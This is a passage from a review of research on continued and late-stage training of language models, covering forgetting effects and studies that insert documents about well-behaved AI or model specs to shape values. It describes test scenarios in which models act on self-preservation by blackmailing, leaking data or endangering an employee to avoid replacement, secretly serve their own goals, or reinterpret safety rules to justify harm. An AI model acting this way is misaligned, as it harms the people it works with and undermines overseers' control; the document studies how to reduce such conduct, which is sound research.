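A separate phase usually begins by raising a learning rate that pretraining had decayed, and this alone can do harm. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) started with a Pythia 410M model that had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile dataset. They raised its learning rate again ("re-warming") and trained it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer dataset from similar sources. Loss on the Pile rose quickly, and rose more when the peak learning rate was higher. At the end of training, the runs with higher peaks were better on SlimPajama and worse on the Pile. A longer warm-up did not help, as lengths between zero and 2% of the data all gave about the same losses after 50 billion tokens.

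Next, they re-warmed the same model but continued training on the Pile, so the data did not change. The loss on the Pile rose in much the same way and did not fully recover within 50 billion tokens. So a further training phase can weaken a model even when nothing in the new documents conflicts with the old ones. This is another reason to use a matched control. If both models go through the same learning-rate schedule, re-warming affects both, and the remaining difference comes from the documents.

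A year later, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, measured a model's abilities as well as its loss. They trained OpenLLaMA 3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text and tested it every 5 billion. Its accuracy on four sets of medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting level. Its loss on medical articles fell throughout, so the model was still learning medicine while its test accuracy dropped. Its common-sense scores also dipped and recovered. This temporary drop is called the stability gap, a term from earlier research on image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues use the term for a much briefer effect, a spike in the loss over the first few steps when training starts at the full learning rate with no warm-up.

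Guo and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the gradient into a part that fits the new material and a part that preserves old skills. The preserving part is nearly zero at first, like $g_{\text{old}}$ at the start of the two-parameter example, and grows only after the old skills have got worse. Predicting medical web pages still requires grammar and general knowledge, so continued training on them can eventually repair those skills. The evidence for this explanation is fairly indirect. The model's lower layers at first changed more than 1.35 times as much, relative to their size, as its upper layers, which the researchers associate with task skills. The run on unchanged Pile data suggests that re-warming the learning rate could also produce such a dip.

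In that medical experiment, a late-stage phase of 300 million tokens would have ended long before the first test, so the published curve doesn't show how far accuracy had fallen by then. A short phase may stop during the drop and leave the recovery to post-training.

Later work looked for ways to shorten or avoid the drop. Guo and colleagues found that models recovered faster with several passes over the best 5 billion medical tokens than with one pass over all 50 billion. They got the best results on the fourth pass, and they cite earlier studies in which models got worse after about four. They also report that Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) moved an English model to German text and matched the results of complete retraining by re-warming the learning rate, decaying it again and using replay.

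### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

More pretraining normally improves a base model, but it may also make the model easier for later training to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) finetuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on the same conversations. The base model improved throughout pretraining. After finetuning, however, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did roughly as well as one with half as much pretraining.

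All these checkpoints came from one run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates, which might have caused the difference. To rule that out, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models (15 to 90 million parameters) on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate to zero in every case. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise raised its loss on ordinary web text, and the same was true of finetuning at a fixed learning rate. When they chose the best learning rate for each finetuning task, longer pretraining still eventually hurt on some but not all tasks.

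They also give a mathematical account for a very simple network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives noise something new to disrupt. If the layers have width $d$ and the noise has variance $\gamma^2$, then after the noise the extra feature changes the loss by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

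This is positive once $\sigma_n$ is below $2d\gamma^2$. From then on, each feature the network learns makes it perform worse after the disturbance, and a larger disturbance makes this start earlier.

It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. OLMo-1B became worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or some 2,500 per parameter. The researchers found no such decline in a seven-billion-parameter model at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. Gupta and colleagues likewise found no advantage in restarting from earlier checkpoints of Pythia 410M, which was trained on about 730 tokens per parameter. If this ratio matters most, Tice and colleagues' models, with 70 or 80 tokens per parameter, were probably less prone to losing abilities than many commercial models. Llama 3 8B, for example, had nearly 1,900.

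### Lack of capacity or poor optimisation

Further training might erase an old ability because the model has no room left and must overwrite it, or because nothing in the new training preserves it, even though the model has room. Marek and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. Language models can store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a small model pretrained for a very long time should be nearly full.

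Researchers pretrained two models of 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then finetuned both on Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on old text. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, however the penalty was set. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. These results are good evidence that a model's capacity limits how far forgetting can be reduced, at least in tiny models.

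Most of the forgetting was above that floor. With a weak penalty, every model, even those with plenty of spare capacity, reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a great deal. A strong penalty nearly eliminated forgetting in a model of 205 million parameters finetuned on mathematics. A high learning rate in pretraining also reduced forgetting, perhaps because it leads to solutions with less curvature, and so did a low rate in finetuning. Lowering the finetuning rate brought diminishing returns, though, and below a certain point halving it only doubled the number of steps needed to learn the same amount of Spanish. Similarly, in the two-parameter example, two steps at a rate of 0.05 raise the old loss to 0.067, compared with 0.07 for one step at 0.1.

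Nearly all of those models had fewer than 50 million parameters, but the experiment with invented authors supports the same conclusion in a larger model. Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a schedule that lowered the learning rate on high-loss batches. The model learned about the authors as well as it did with the ordinary schedule (83.3% correct), and its average on four general tests did not fall. With the ordinary schedule, that average fell by 9.6 points. If the model had run out of capacity, changing the schedule alone could not have prevented this loss, so optimisation must have caused most of it.

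Capacity is unlikely to be a problem for behaviour documents either. If a model stored half a bit from each of the 340 million tokens in OpenAI's collection, it would need 170 million bits. That is probably an overestimate, since the documents are thousands of variations on a few themes. A model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 to 32 billion bits, so the documents would take up at most about 1% of its capacity.

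### Tokens that the new documents leave out

The most specific explanation so far is from Han and colleagues (October 2026), who trace much of the forgetting in their experiments to the output embeddings, the part of the model that scores each possible next token. Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers $w_t$. The model multiplies $w_t$ by its internal state $h$ to get the token's score, then converts all the scores into probabilities $p_t$. The gradient for $w_t$ is $(p_t - 1)h$ wherever $t$ is the correct next token and $p_t h$ everywhere else.

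A token that never occurs in the new documents therefore only ever gets the second kind, which lowers its score. Each of these gradients is minute, because the model already gave the token almost no probability. But developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\sqrt{v}$ is its typical magnitude, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. For a steady gradient of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ the fraction is about 0.83, so each step moves the parameter by nearly the full learning rate in the same direction. Over thousands of steps, the token becomes improbable even in old text where it belongs.

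The researchers tested this by freezing parts of the model during training on 40 million tokens of Korean. Freezing the output-embedding parameters with the smallest gradients removed between 31% and 51% of the forgetting in five models, which learned Korean as well as they did without freezing. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings did almost nothing. In the formula, raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings only lowers the fraction in the example from 0.83 to 0.0005, so the absent tokens barely move. This change removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. An eighth model, with 160 million parameters, was unstable at its usual learning rate, and the researchers excluded it from this range. Results could also vary between runs of the same model. Six runs on Pythia 410M gave reductions from 4.6% to 46.6%.

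The headline range comes entirely from Korean text. In smaller sets of models, the same change removed 53% to 73% of the forgetting after training on code and 25% to 68% after training on mathematics. It removed only 6% to 15% after training on Alpaca, a collection of English instructions and replies, compared with 30% to 43% for a Korean counterpart of Alpaca. After English training, most of the forgetting was in the body of the model, where the same parameters carry old abilities and new learning. Raising $\epsilon$ there cut forgetting by about a third in two models, but one of them learned 6.7% less.

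The remedy is therefore poorly suited to English behaviour documents if the concern is English abilities. However, after the Alpaca runs, the researchers measured forgetting only on English, code and mathematics, not on other languages. A phase of only English prose would rarely contain the tokens for Korean or Arabic words, and the gradient would lower those tokens' scores in the same way.

### What English prose about AI would trigger

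Behaviour documents read like web text written by a language model, so another language model should predict them easily. The loss on them starts low, which limits the size of the updates. But the documents are narrow in subject, and hundreds of millions of tokens on one theme could move the parameters steadily in one direction. Generating the documents in many formats and tones probably reduces this effect, but no experiment covered here tests that separately.

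Re-warming the learning rate is a more definite risk. It applies to any separate phase that starts from a fully decayed checkpoint and uses a learning rate high enough to change behaviour, whatever the documents contain. It matters less when developers mix the documents into midtraining, because the model would have gone through that learning-rate schedule anyway. Fragility would make the same updates more harmful to a small model with very long pretraining.

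The closest published case in size and type of text is Faroz (2025), *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models*, which trained a 125-million-parameter model on 400 million tokens of English educational web pages, then extended the training to a billion. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 43.6% to 43.9% after 400 million tokens. Scores on the three benchmarks least related to education fell by 2.1% of their original value, and by 2.9% after a billion tokens. There was no sign of serious damage, but the model had little ability to lose. Its MMLU score rose from 23.0% to 24.9%, when guessing gives 25%. Its score on WinoGrande fell from 52.4% to 50.8%, when guessing gives 50% because each question has two options. The study also had no matched control.

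Abilities that the training documents do not exercise are most at risk. Essays and stories about AI contain plenty of English grammar and general knowledge, so training on them helps to maintain both. They contain little code, few languages other than English and no tool calls. Gemini 3 Flash lost some of its ability to use tools when Google DeepMind trained it on documents of this kind.

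## Early and late insertion compared in models of 6.9 billion parameters

Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI at different points in training, gave all the models the same post-training, and tested their behaviour and general abilities. Adding the documents in a separate phase at the end changed behaviour about as much as adding them throughout. The models that received the documents late averaged about two points below the baseline across seven benchmarks, but it is unclear how much of that loss the documents caused.

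### The models and the documents

The baseline model was pretrained on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a public web collection, and midtrained on 50 billion tokens, with no added documents. Three other models were also trained on the documents. The first had 5 billion document tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, about 1% of each stage. The second had only the 500 million in midtraining. The third had 500 million in the separate billion-token phase, and the other half of that phase was replay. The second and third models were trained on only an eleventh as many document tokens as the first, so the comparison mixes the timing of the documents with their quantity.

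The separate phase lasted only about 240 steps, at 4.2 million tokens per step. Midtraining had ended with a learning rate of zero, and the researchers raised it to 0.000225, three quarters of the pretraining peak, then let it decay to zero again. This kind of re-warming raised the loss of Pythia 410M in experiments by Gupta and colleagues.

The researchers based the documents on their behaviour test. Claude Opus 4.5 read blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety and wrote 2,671 questions about the risks they discuss. For each question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation, takes the well-behaved action and has reasons for avoiding the alternative. Generating a billion tokens of these documents cost about $500, while training one of the models cost about $35,000.

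The researchers also generated documents in which the AI takes the bad action, and used them to train three more models with the same insertion points. They made a "filtered" baseline by using a keyword list to remove most text about AI from the training data, and added the well-behaved documents to the filtered data at each of the three points. These models are useful for checking the capability results.

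### The misalignment questions

Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one example, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it appear to follow the specification while being loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action always offers a practical advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt (four wordings, each with the options in both orders).

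Claude also wrote 1,503 questions from an AI safety textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for these. These questions test whether a model has learned something more general than the right answers to particular scenarios. But this is a fairly modest test of generalisation, because Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about similar risks.

The questions are also easy for a strong model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when prompted to pick what a misaligned AI would choose. Low scores therefore show that a model chooses plainly good behaviour when given a description of the options, but they are weaker evidence about what it would do during a long task with tools.

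### Behaviour before and after post-training

The table gives the misalignment rates in per cent. The post-training figures are for prompts with no instruction to behave well.

| Documents added | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
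| Throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| In midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| In a separate phase afterwards | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

In the base models, inserting the documents late had a larger effect than inserting them early, even though the late-insertion models saw far fewer of them. The rates also settled fairly early in midtraining, which suggests that even 500 million tokens may be more than necessary.

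The separate phase had no matched control, but for behaviour, a comparison with the documents about badly behaved AI makes up for much of this. A separate phase of the same length on those documents raised the misalignment rate on the article questions to 73.5%. The two phases used the same schedule and amount of text but moved the model in opposite directions, so the content of the documents must have caused most of the change.

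The baseline's rate of 45% is close to the 50% that random choice would give. Some of its misaligned answers may therefore reflect a poor grasp of the questions, or no particular expectation about what an AI would do, rather than a preference for misaligned actions. The documents could have improved the score by supplying that expectation.

Post-training reduced the baseline's misalignment but increased it in all three models that had seen the aligned documents. This comparison is rough because the prompts for base models and assistants differed slightly. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to a difference in subject matter. Their post-training safety data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic text or dangerous information, while the documents concerned AI systems that deceive people or seek power. This explains why post-training did little to reinforce the documents'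 effect, but explains less fully why it partly reversed that effect.

After post-training, the separate phase did nearly as well as adding the documents throughout. The two-point difference between them on the article questions is small compared with the variation across prompts (the standard errors of the two rates are 0.7 and 1.5 points). Among the models with filtered data, the separate phase did better, at 11.9% compared with 15.6% for adding the documents throughout. Adding the documents only in midtraining was the least effective method in both groups. The midtraining-only and separate-phase models were trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the difference may come from concentration, since the documents made up half of the separate phase, or from recency, since they came immediately before post-training.

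The size of the benefit depends on the baseline. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of similar size with more extensive post-training, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time with the same prompts, the same rate as the model with the separate phase. The documents might have improved OLMo 3 too, but a developer with strong post-training would probably see a smaller fall than the one from 35% to 15%.

The close match between documents and questions also matters. In other midtraining experiments, the researchers used 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a steadfast AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*. This reduced the misalignment rate much less than the documents written around the questions did. The researchers suggest that much of the fiction was plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model cannot generalise from a loyal companion in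 a story to a decision about its own shutdown. They also accept that the main documents may have worked better primarily because they resembled the test.

### The capability results

Tice and colleagues tested the models on seven benchmarks after post-training. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, they used PopQA for factual knowledge, ARC Easy for school science, PIQA for physical common sense, IFEval for following instructions and CUTE for working with the individual characters in words. Scores are percentages, and the averages are recomputed from the seven scores.

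| Documents added | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49.3 |
| Throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 44.7 |
| In midtraining only | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 11 | 32 | 47.1 |
| In a separate phase afterwards | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 32 | 47.4 |

The researchers estimated the capability loss at 2 to 4 percentage points, using averages rounded to whole numbers. Recomputed from the individual scores, the loss is 4.6 points when the documents are inserted throughout training, 2.1 when they are inserted only in midtraining, and 1.9 when they are inserted in a separate phase. The individual scores are also rounded, so these figures could be off by a few tenths of a point. Late insertion therefore seems to reduce capability less than insertion throughout training,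 and it is nearly as effective.

Some individual benchmarks changed more than the averages. The researchers describe MMLU as "largely consistent", but both late models' scores fell from 53% to 47%. PIQA fell by eight points in the midtraining-only model and by three in the model with the separate phase. PIQA has two options per question, so correcting for guessing makes these losses larger. On the simple assumption that a model either can answer a question or guesses at random, a score of 66% means it can answer about 32% of the questions, and a score of 58% means about 16%. GSM8K rose slightly in both late models.

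Sampling error can account for some of these changes but not all of them. The standard test sets contain about 14,000 questions for MMLU, 2,400 for ARC Easy, 1,800 for PIQA, 1,319 for GSM8K and 541 for IFEval. If the researchers used those sets, the 95% intervals on a difference between two models, without pairing, are roughly:

| Benchmark | Interval on a difference | Change, midtraining only | Change, separate phase |
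|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | ±1.2 | −6 | −6 |
| ARC Easy | ±2.1 | −2 | −2 |
| PIQA | ±3.1 | −8 | −3 |
| GSM8K | ±3.6 | +2 | +1 |
| IFEval | ±5.8 | 0 | −1 |

Both MMLU losses and the larger PIQA loss are well outside these intervals. The small gains in mathematics and the losses on ARC Easy are within them. The IFEval result is only weak evidence that instruction following did not decline, since a loss of four or five points could easily have gone undetected. In the model trained with the documents throughout, the losses of 11 points on ARC Easy, 11 on PIQA and 5 on GSM8K are also too large to be explained by sampling error.

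### Whether the documents caused the losses

These intervals do not cover differences between training runs, and the researchers trained only one model for each condition. The study's other models can be used as a partial check. The next table gives the change in the seven-benchmark average, in points, relative to the baseline with the same kind of data.

| Documents and training data | Throughout | Midtraining only | Separate phase |
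|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved AI, ordinary data | −4.6 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Well-behaved AI, filtered data | −1.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Badly behaved AI, ordinary data | −3.3 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

With filtered data, adding the same documents late did not lower the average score. The seven percentages for the model with the separate phase add up to 335, the same total as for the filtered baseline. MMLU fell by only one point in both late models, from 53% to 52%, and PIQA changed from 65% to 69% with midtraining only and to 64% with the separate phase. It's hard to see why removing text about AI from pretraining would protect a model's knowledge of history or physics, so chance differences between runs may be the explanation. But the two late models with ordinary data both lost six points on MMLU, which would be quite a coincidence. The researchers gave MMLU questions with no worked examples in the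 prompt, so the documents could also have changed how these models answer rather than what they know. Reading the newly wrong answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

The model that had a separate phase of documents about badly behaved AI is the closest to a matched control for abilities. It went through the same re-warming, with the same amount of replay and synthetic text, and its average fell by only 0.4 points, so re-warming seems to have done little harm that was still visible after post-training. This comparison leaves about 1.5 points that could be due to the content of the documents about well-behaved AI or to chance, and the effect of displacement remains unmeasured.

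PIQA scores follow a different pattern. With ordinary data, they fell to nearly the same level with either kind of document. Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI gave scores of 55% and 54% when added throughout training, 58% for both when added only in midtraining, and 63% for both when added in the separate phase. The good behaviour in the documents is therefore unlikely to be the cause. A shared feature of the synthetic text could be responsible, although PIQA scores did not fall in this way in the models trained on filtered data.

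Tice and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the pretraining data was reshuffled, but this applies only to the model that had documents throughout training, because the late-insertion models started from checkpoints in the baseline's training run.

The other explanation is that the DCLM dataset was tuned on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding any untuned text might lower those four scores. The results partly fit this explanation. In the midtraining-only model, the average of the four tuned benchmarks fell by 3.5 points and the average of the other three by 0.3. In the model with the separate phase, the falls were 2.5 and 1.0 points. But the documents about badly behaved AI were also untuned, and a separate phase of training on them lowered the four tuned benchmarks by only about 0.3 points. The other three benchmarks are also less likely to reveal a loss,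 because PopQA scores were already near 10% and post-training included much practice in following instructions.

All the published scores were measured after post-training, which could have repaired or hidden earlier damage. Post-training included about 270,000 mathematics conversations, some in the style of GSM8K, and the multiple-choice questions from midtraining, rewritten as chats. None of the seven benchmarks tests programming, tool use or languages other than English, the abilities that training on essays about AI exercises least.

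### Reflections added from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, argue that developers should begin shaping a model's values much earlier. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and found that text expressing an AI's values influenced those values more when it appeared throughout pretraining than when it appeared only at the end.

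The researchers added short reflections to ordinary web pages. They gave a language model part of a page and a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and autonomy, and the model wrote a first-person reflection of about 50 tokens. They inserted the reflection at a random point in the page, after a special marker that later also introduced the assistant's replies. About 10% of the pages received reflections, made up of every page that a classifier had flagged as harmful and a random sample of harmless ones. The reflections came to 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training data. Writing them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as pretraining one of the models.

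One model received the reflections throughout training, a second only in midtraining (here the last tenth of pretraining, when the learning rate falls to zero), and a third in both periods. Two baselines received none. The early and midtraining-only models received exactly the same set of reflections, so this comparison separates timing from quantity better than the one by Tice and colleagues. All the models then had supervised finetuning on 300,000 conversations, with replies from the same language model that wrote the reflections, but no preference training or reinforcement learning.

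Minder and colleagues tested whether the models followed the constitution with 678 four-option questions. In one, the organiser of a town composting scheme has to choose how to get more households to sign up. The right answer is to publish the real savings and let people decide, and the wrong ones include door tags that shame households for not taking part. The researchers also used a set of two-option dilemmas that the reflections did not target, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. When they checked the labels that mark an action in these dilemmas as risky, only 43% were clearly correct, so they scored only the dilemmas with correct labels. (The order of the models was the same either way.)

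The early model chose risky actions about 18 points less often than the ordinary baseline and 19 points less often than the midtraining-only model, so adding the reflections only in midtraining produced no improvement on these dilemmas. On the 217 hardest constitution questions, the early model scored about 14 points higher than the midtraining-only model, with an unpaired sampling interval of roughly ±9. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the baselines and the midtraining-only model ranked learning and creativity highest.

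These advantages were smaller in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, where the early model scored higher than the midtraining-only model by about 4 points on the dilemmas and 7 on the hardest constitution questions. Larger models with more training may benefit more from early insertion, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, especially as the number of parameters and the amount of data both changed.

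All the models with reflections were better than the baselines at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The midtraining-only model did at least as well as the early one. Late insertion was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, even though it did not change the values that the dilemmas measure.

The researchers tested capabilities on 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, PIQA, GSM8K and IFEval. They report that the reflections generally preserved these abilities, except for a small drop in the 3-billion-parameter models that had reflections in midtraining. The smaller models had no such drop. The researchers suggest that the drop was random variation, or that the model used capacity for the assistant's character that it would otherwise have used for facts. Capacity seems the less likely cause, because the early model learned the same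 reflections without a reported loss. In midtraining, each page with a reflection also took up a whole training sequence, most of it padding, so the stage needed nearly three times as many steps as the ordinary end of pretraining. This schedule could have affected abilities whatever the reflections contained.

### Why the two studies differ on timing

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Tice and colleagues also found midtraining alone less effective than insertion throughout: after post-training, the misalignment rate was 24.2% with midtraining alone and 13.2% with insertion throughout. Their case for late insertion depends mainly on a separate, concentrated phase after midtraining, which Minder and colleagues did not test. A developer could accept both sets of results and still choose to add that phase.

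The two tests also differ in how far they are from the training text. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each of their main questions, and even their textbook questions have the same form and similar subjects. The reflections are comments on whatever a web page contained, and a model has to generalise a long way from them to decide what an AI should do about a fraudulent drug trial. Late training may be enough to teach responses to familiar situations, while broader values may need more varied exposure. The jailbreak results fit this idea, since half of the annotated text came from pages flagged as harmful and the finetuning data included examples of safe replies to harmful requests. The idea remains a hypothesis, because neither study used both kinds of text.

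The midtraining-only model may also have done badly for reasons other than timing. During its midtraining, the researchers computed the loss on annotated pages only for the reflections, with the pages as context, whereas the early model learned to predict each page and its reflection together. When the researchers trained a small model with reflections from the start but removed the loss on the harmful pages, it followed the constitution about as poorly as a model trained with no reflections. Some of the apparent advantage of early insertion could therefore come from learning each page and its reflection together.

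Third-person reflections did equally badly in those small-model experiments. This is surprising because the documents from Tice and colleagues succeeded, and they also mostly describe AI systems from the outside. The difference is probably that those documents describe what an AI does in a particular situation, whereas a third-person comment on a web page does little to connect the opinion with the model's own role.

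Post-training also affected the two methods differently. The early model had an advantage on the dilemmas only when the finetuning replies resembled the reflections, and the early reflections helped little when the original replies from public datasets were used. Tice and colleagues used ordinary public post-training data and still found a large effect from their documents at all three insertion points. The learning rate is a less promising explanation because its late-stage peak was similar in the two studies, at 0.000225 and 0.0002.

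## Training on documents that explain a model's intended values

The documents that Tice and colleagues used mostly show an AI behaving well in a particular situation. Researchers working with Anthropic have since trained models on documents that explain a model's intended values and the reasons for them. Late-stage training on these documents made models much less likely to blackmail people or leak company data, especially when it was followed by chat training on the same values. There is much less evidence about how it affects the models' capabilities.

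Li and colleagues call their version model spec midtraining. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its models should behave. The developer trains a model on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec, then finetunes it on chats in which an assistant follows the spec. The model is meant to learn the principles and the reasons for them from the documents, and to learn to act on them from the chats.

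### The same chats with two explanations

In their cheese experiment, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different documents, then finetuned both on identical chats. Each copy ended up favouring either affordable or American things, depending on which documents it had trained on. The results are averages over four training runs.

Other models were trained on the same documents, then on general chats that did not mention cheese. They expressed the intended value less often than the models trained on both the documents and the cheese chats. So the cheese chats seem to have contributed, but this comparison does not show that the documents changed what the models learned from those chats. The cheese chats might have had the same effect on a model that had never seen the documents.

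There are two ways the documents could work. They could cause a general shift, in which reading about American values makes a model more pro-American whatever chats it sees later. Or they could change how the model generalises from the chats, which is what model spec midtraining is for. To separate the two, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, use an interaction formula. If $T$ is how often a model expresses the value, the formula can be arranged as

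$$I = (T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{documents}}) - (T_{\text{chats}} - T_{\text{neither}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the cheese chats on a model that has seen the documents, and the second is their effect on a model that has not. Suppose a model expresses the value 40% of the time with neither, 45% with the chats, 60% with the documents and 65% with both. The documents clearly work, since adding them to the chats raises the rate from 45% to 65%. But the chats add five points with or without the documents, so $I$ is zero and the whole effect of the documents is a general shift. If the rate with both were 80%, the chats would add 20 points to the documents' effect instead of five, and $I$ would be 15 points.

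Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could with six open models, but some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable. They made three versions of each model (no documents, affordability documents and American documents) and finetuned each version with and without the cheese chats. The table gives $I$ as a proportion (0.10 is ten percentage points), with 95% intervals in brackets.

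| Model | Affordability | American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.101) |

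Six of the twelve results are clearly positive, one (Gemma on American values) is marginal, and five are indistinguishable from zero. The average effect is about 0.06. Baines and colleagues describe the effects as small and inconsistent. For example, Mistral Nemo has the largest effect for affordability and almost none for American values, while Llama has the largest for American values and none for affordability. Each result comes from a single training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs, and some of the inconsistency may be due to chance.

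$I$ can be positive even when the chats weaken the value that the documents describe. With the American documents, OLMo was less pro-American with the cheese chats than without them, so the first bracket in the formula is negative. For $I$ to be 0.092, the chats must have lowered the score of the model without documents by even more. The documents therefore limited how much the chats eroded the value, whereas a developer would hope for the chats to bring it out.

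The general shift was easier to reproduce. In several models, the documents strengthened the value whether or not training on the cheese chats followed. This may be enough for a developer who only wants to instil a value the documents discuss at length, but it is less useful to one who hopes a few chats will bring out a whole set of principles.

### The agentic misalignment test

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. They used a test that Anthropic published in 2025. The model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger, but it has to find the opportunity itself while reading a long series of emails and using tools. The score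 is the share of attempts in which the model takes a harmful action, averaged over several scenarios.

For this experiment, the researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. After training the models on the documents, the researchers finetuned them on single-exchange chats that followed the spec. The test was quite different from these chats, which had no tools or long email histories.

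Some chats included the assistant's reasoning before its reply. This follows deliberative alignment, an earlier method that trains models to reason about written rules. The table gives misalignment rates (%) for models trained on chats with reasoning. The columns marked "retest" give results from Baines and colleagues, who tested the released models again.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Retest | Qwen3-32B | Retest |
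|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 68 | 67.4 | 54 | 50.9 |
| Chats only | 48 | 47.9 | 14 | 14.0 |
| Documents, then chats | 5 | 3.3 | 7 | 10.7 |

The retest confirms the large improvement in Qwen2.5, where adding the documents lowered the rate by more than 40 points compared with the chats alone. In Qwen3, most of the reduction came from the chats. Adding the documents lowered the rate by a further 7 points in the original results and about 3 in the retest.

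The benefit of the documents also depends on how many chats follow. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000. The models trained on the documents did better at every number of chats. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer chats to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer ordinary chats, or 10 times fewer chats that included reasoning. But with enough reasoning chats, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents. On this test, then, the documents mainly reduced the amount of finetuning data Qwen3 needed, though the researchers note that a harder test might still find a difference with that many reasoning chats. These comparisons used one training run each.

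The table has no matched control trained on neutral documents, so extra training of any kind could account for some of the improvement. But a separate comparison shows that the content of the documents matters. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided each rule into many narrower ones. The amount of training was the same for all three.

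Explanations and extra, more specific rules both lowered misalignment compared with the bare rules. The bare rules also introduced a new fault that the researchers call policy misuse, where the model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Policy misuse appeared in 20% of Qwen2.5's cases with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A model trained on unexplained rules may therefore learn to cite them without learning their purpose.

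### Finetuning examples that oppose the spec

In practice, some finetuning examples may conflict with a model's spec. Baines and colleagues tested the effect of such conflicts by having Claude Opus 4.6 write answers that went against the spec for some of the nearly 10,000 chats. These replaced the original answers, so the questions and the number of examples stayed the same.

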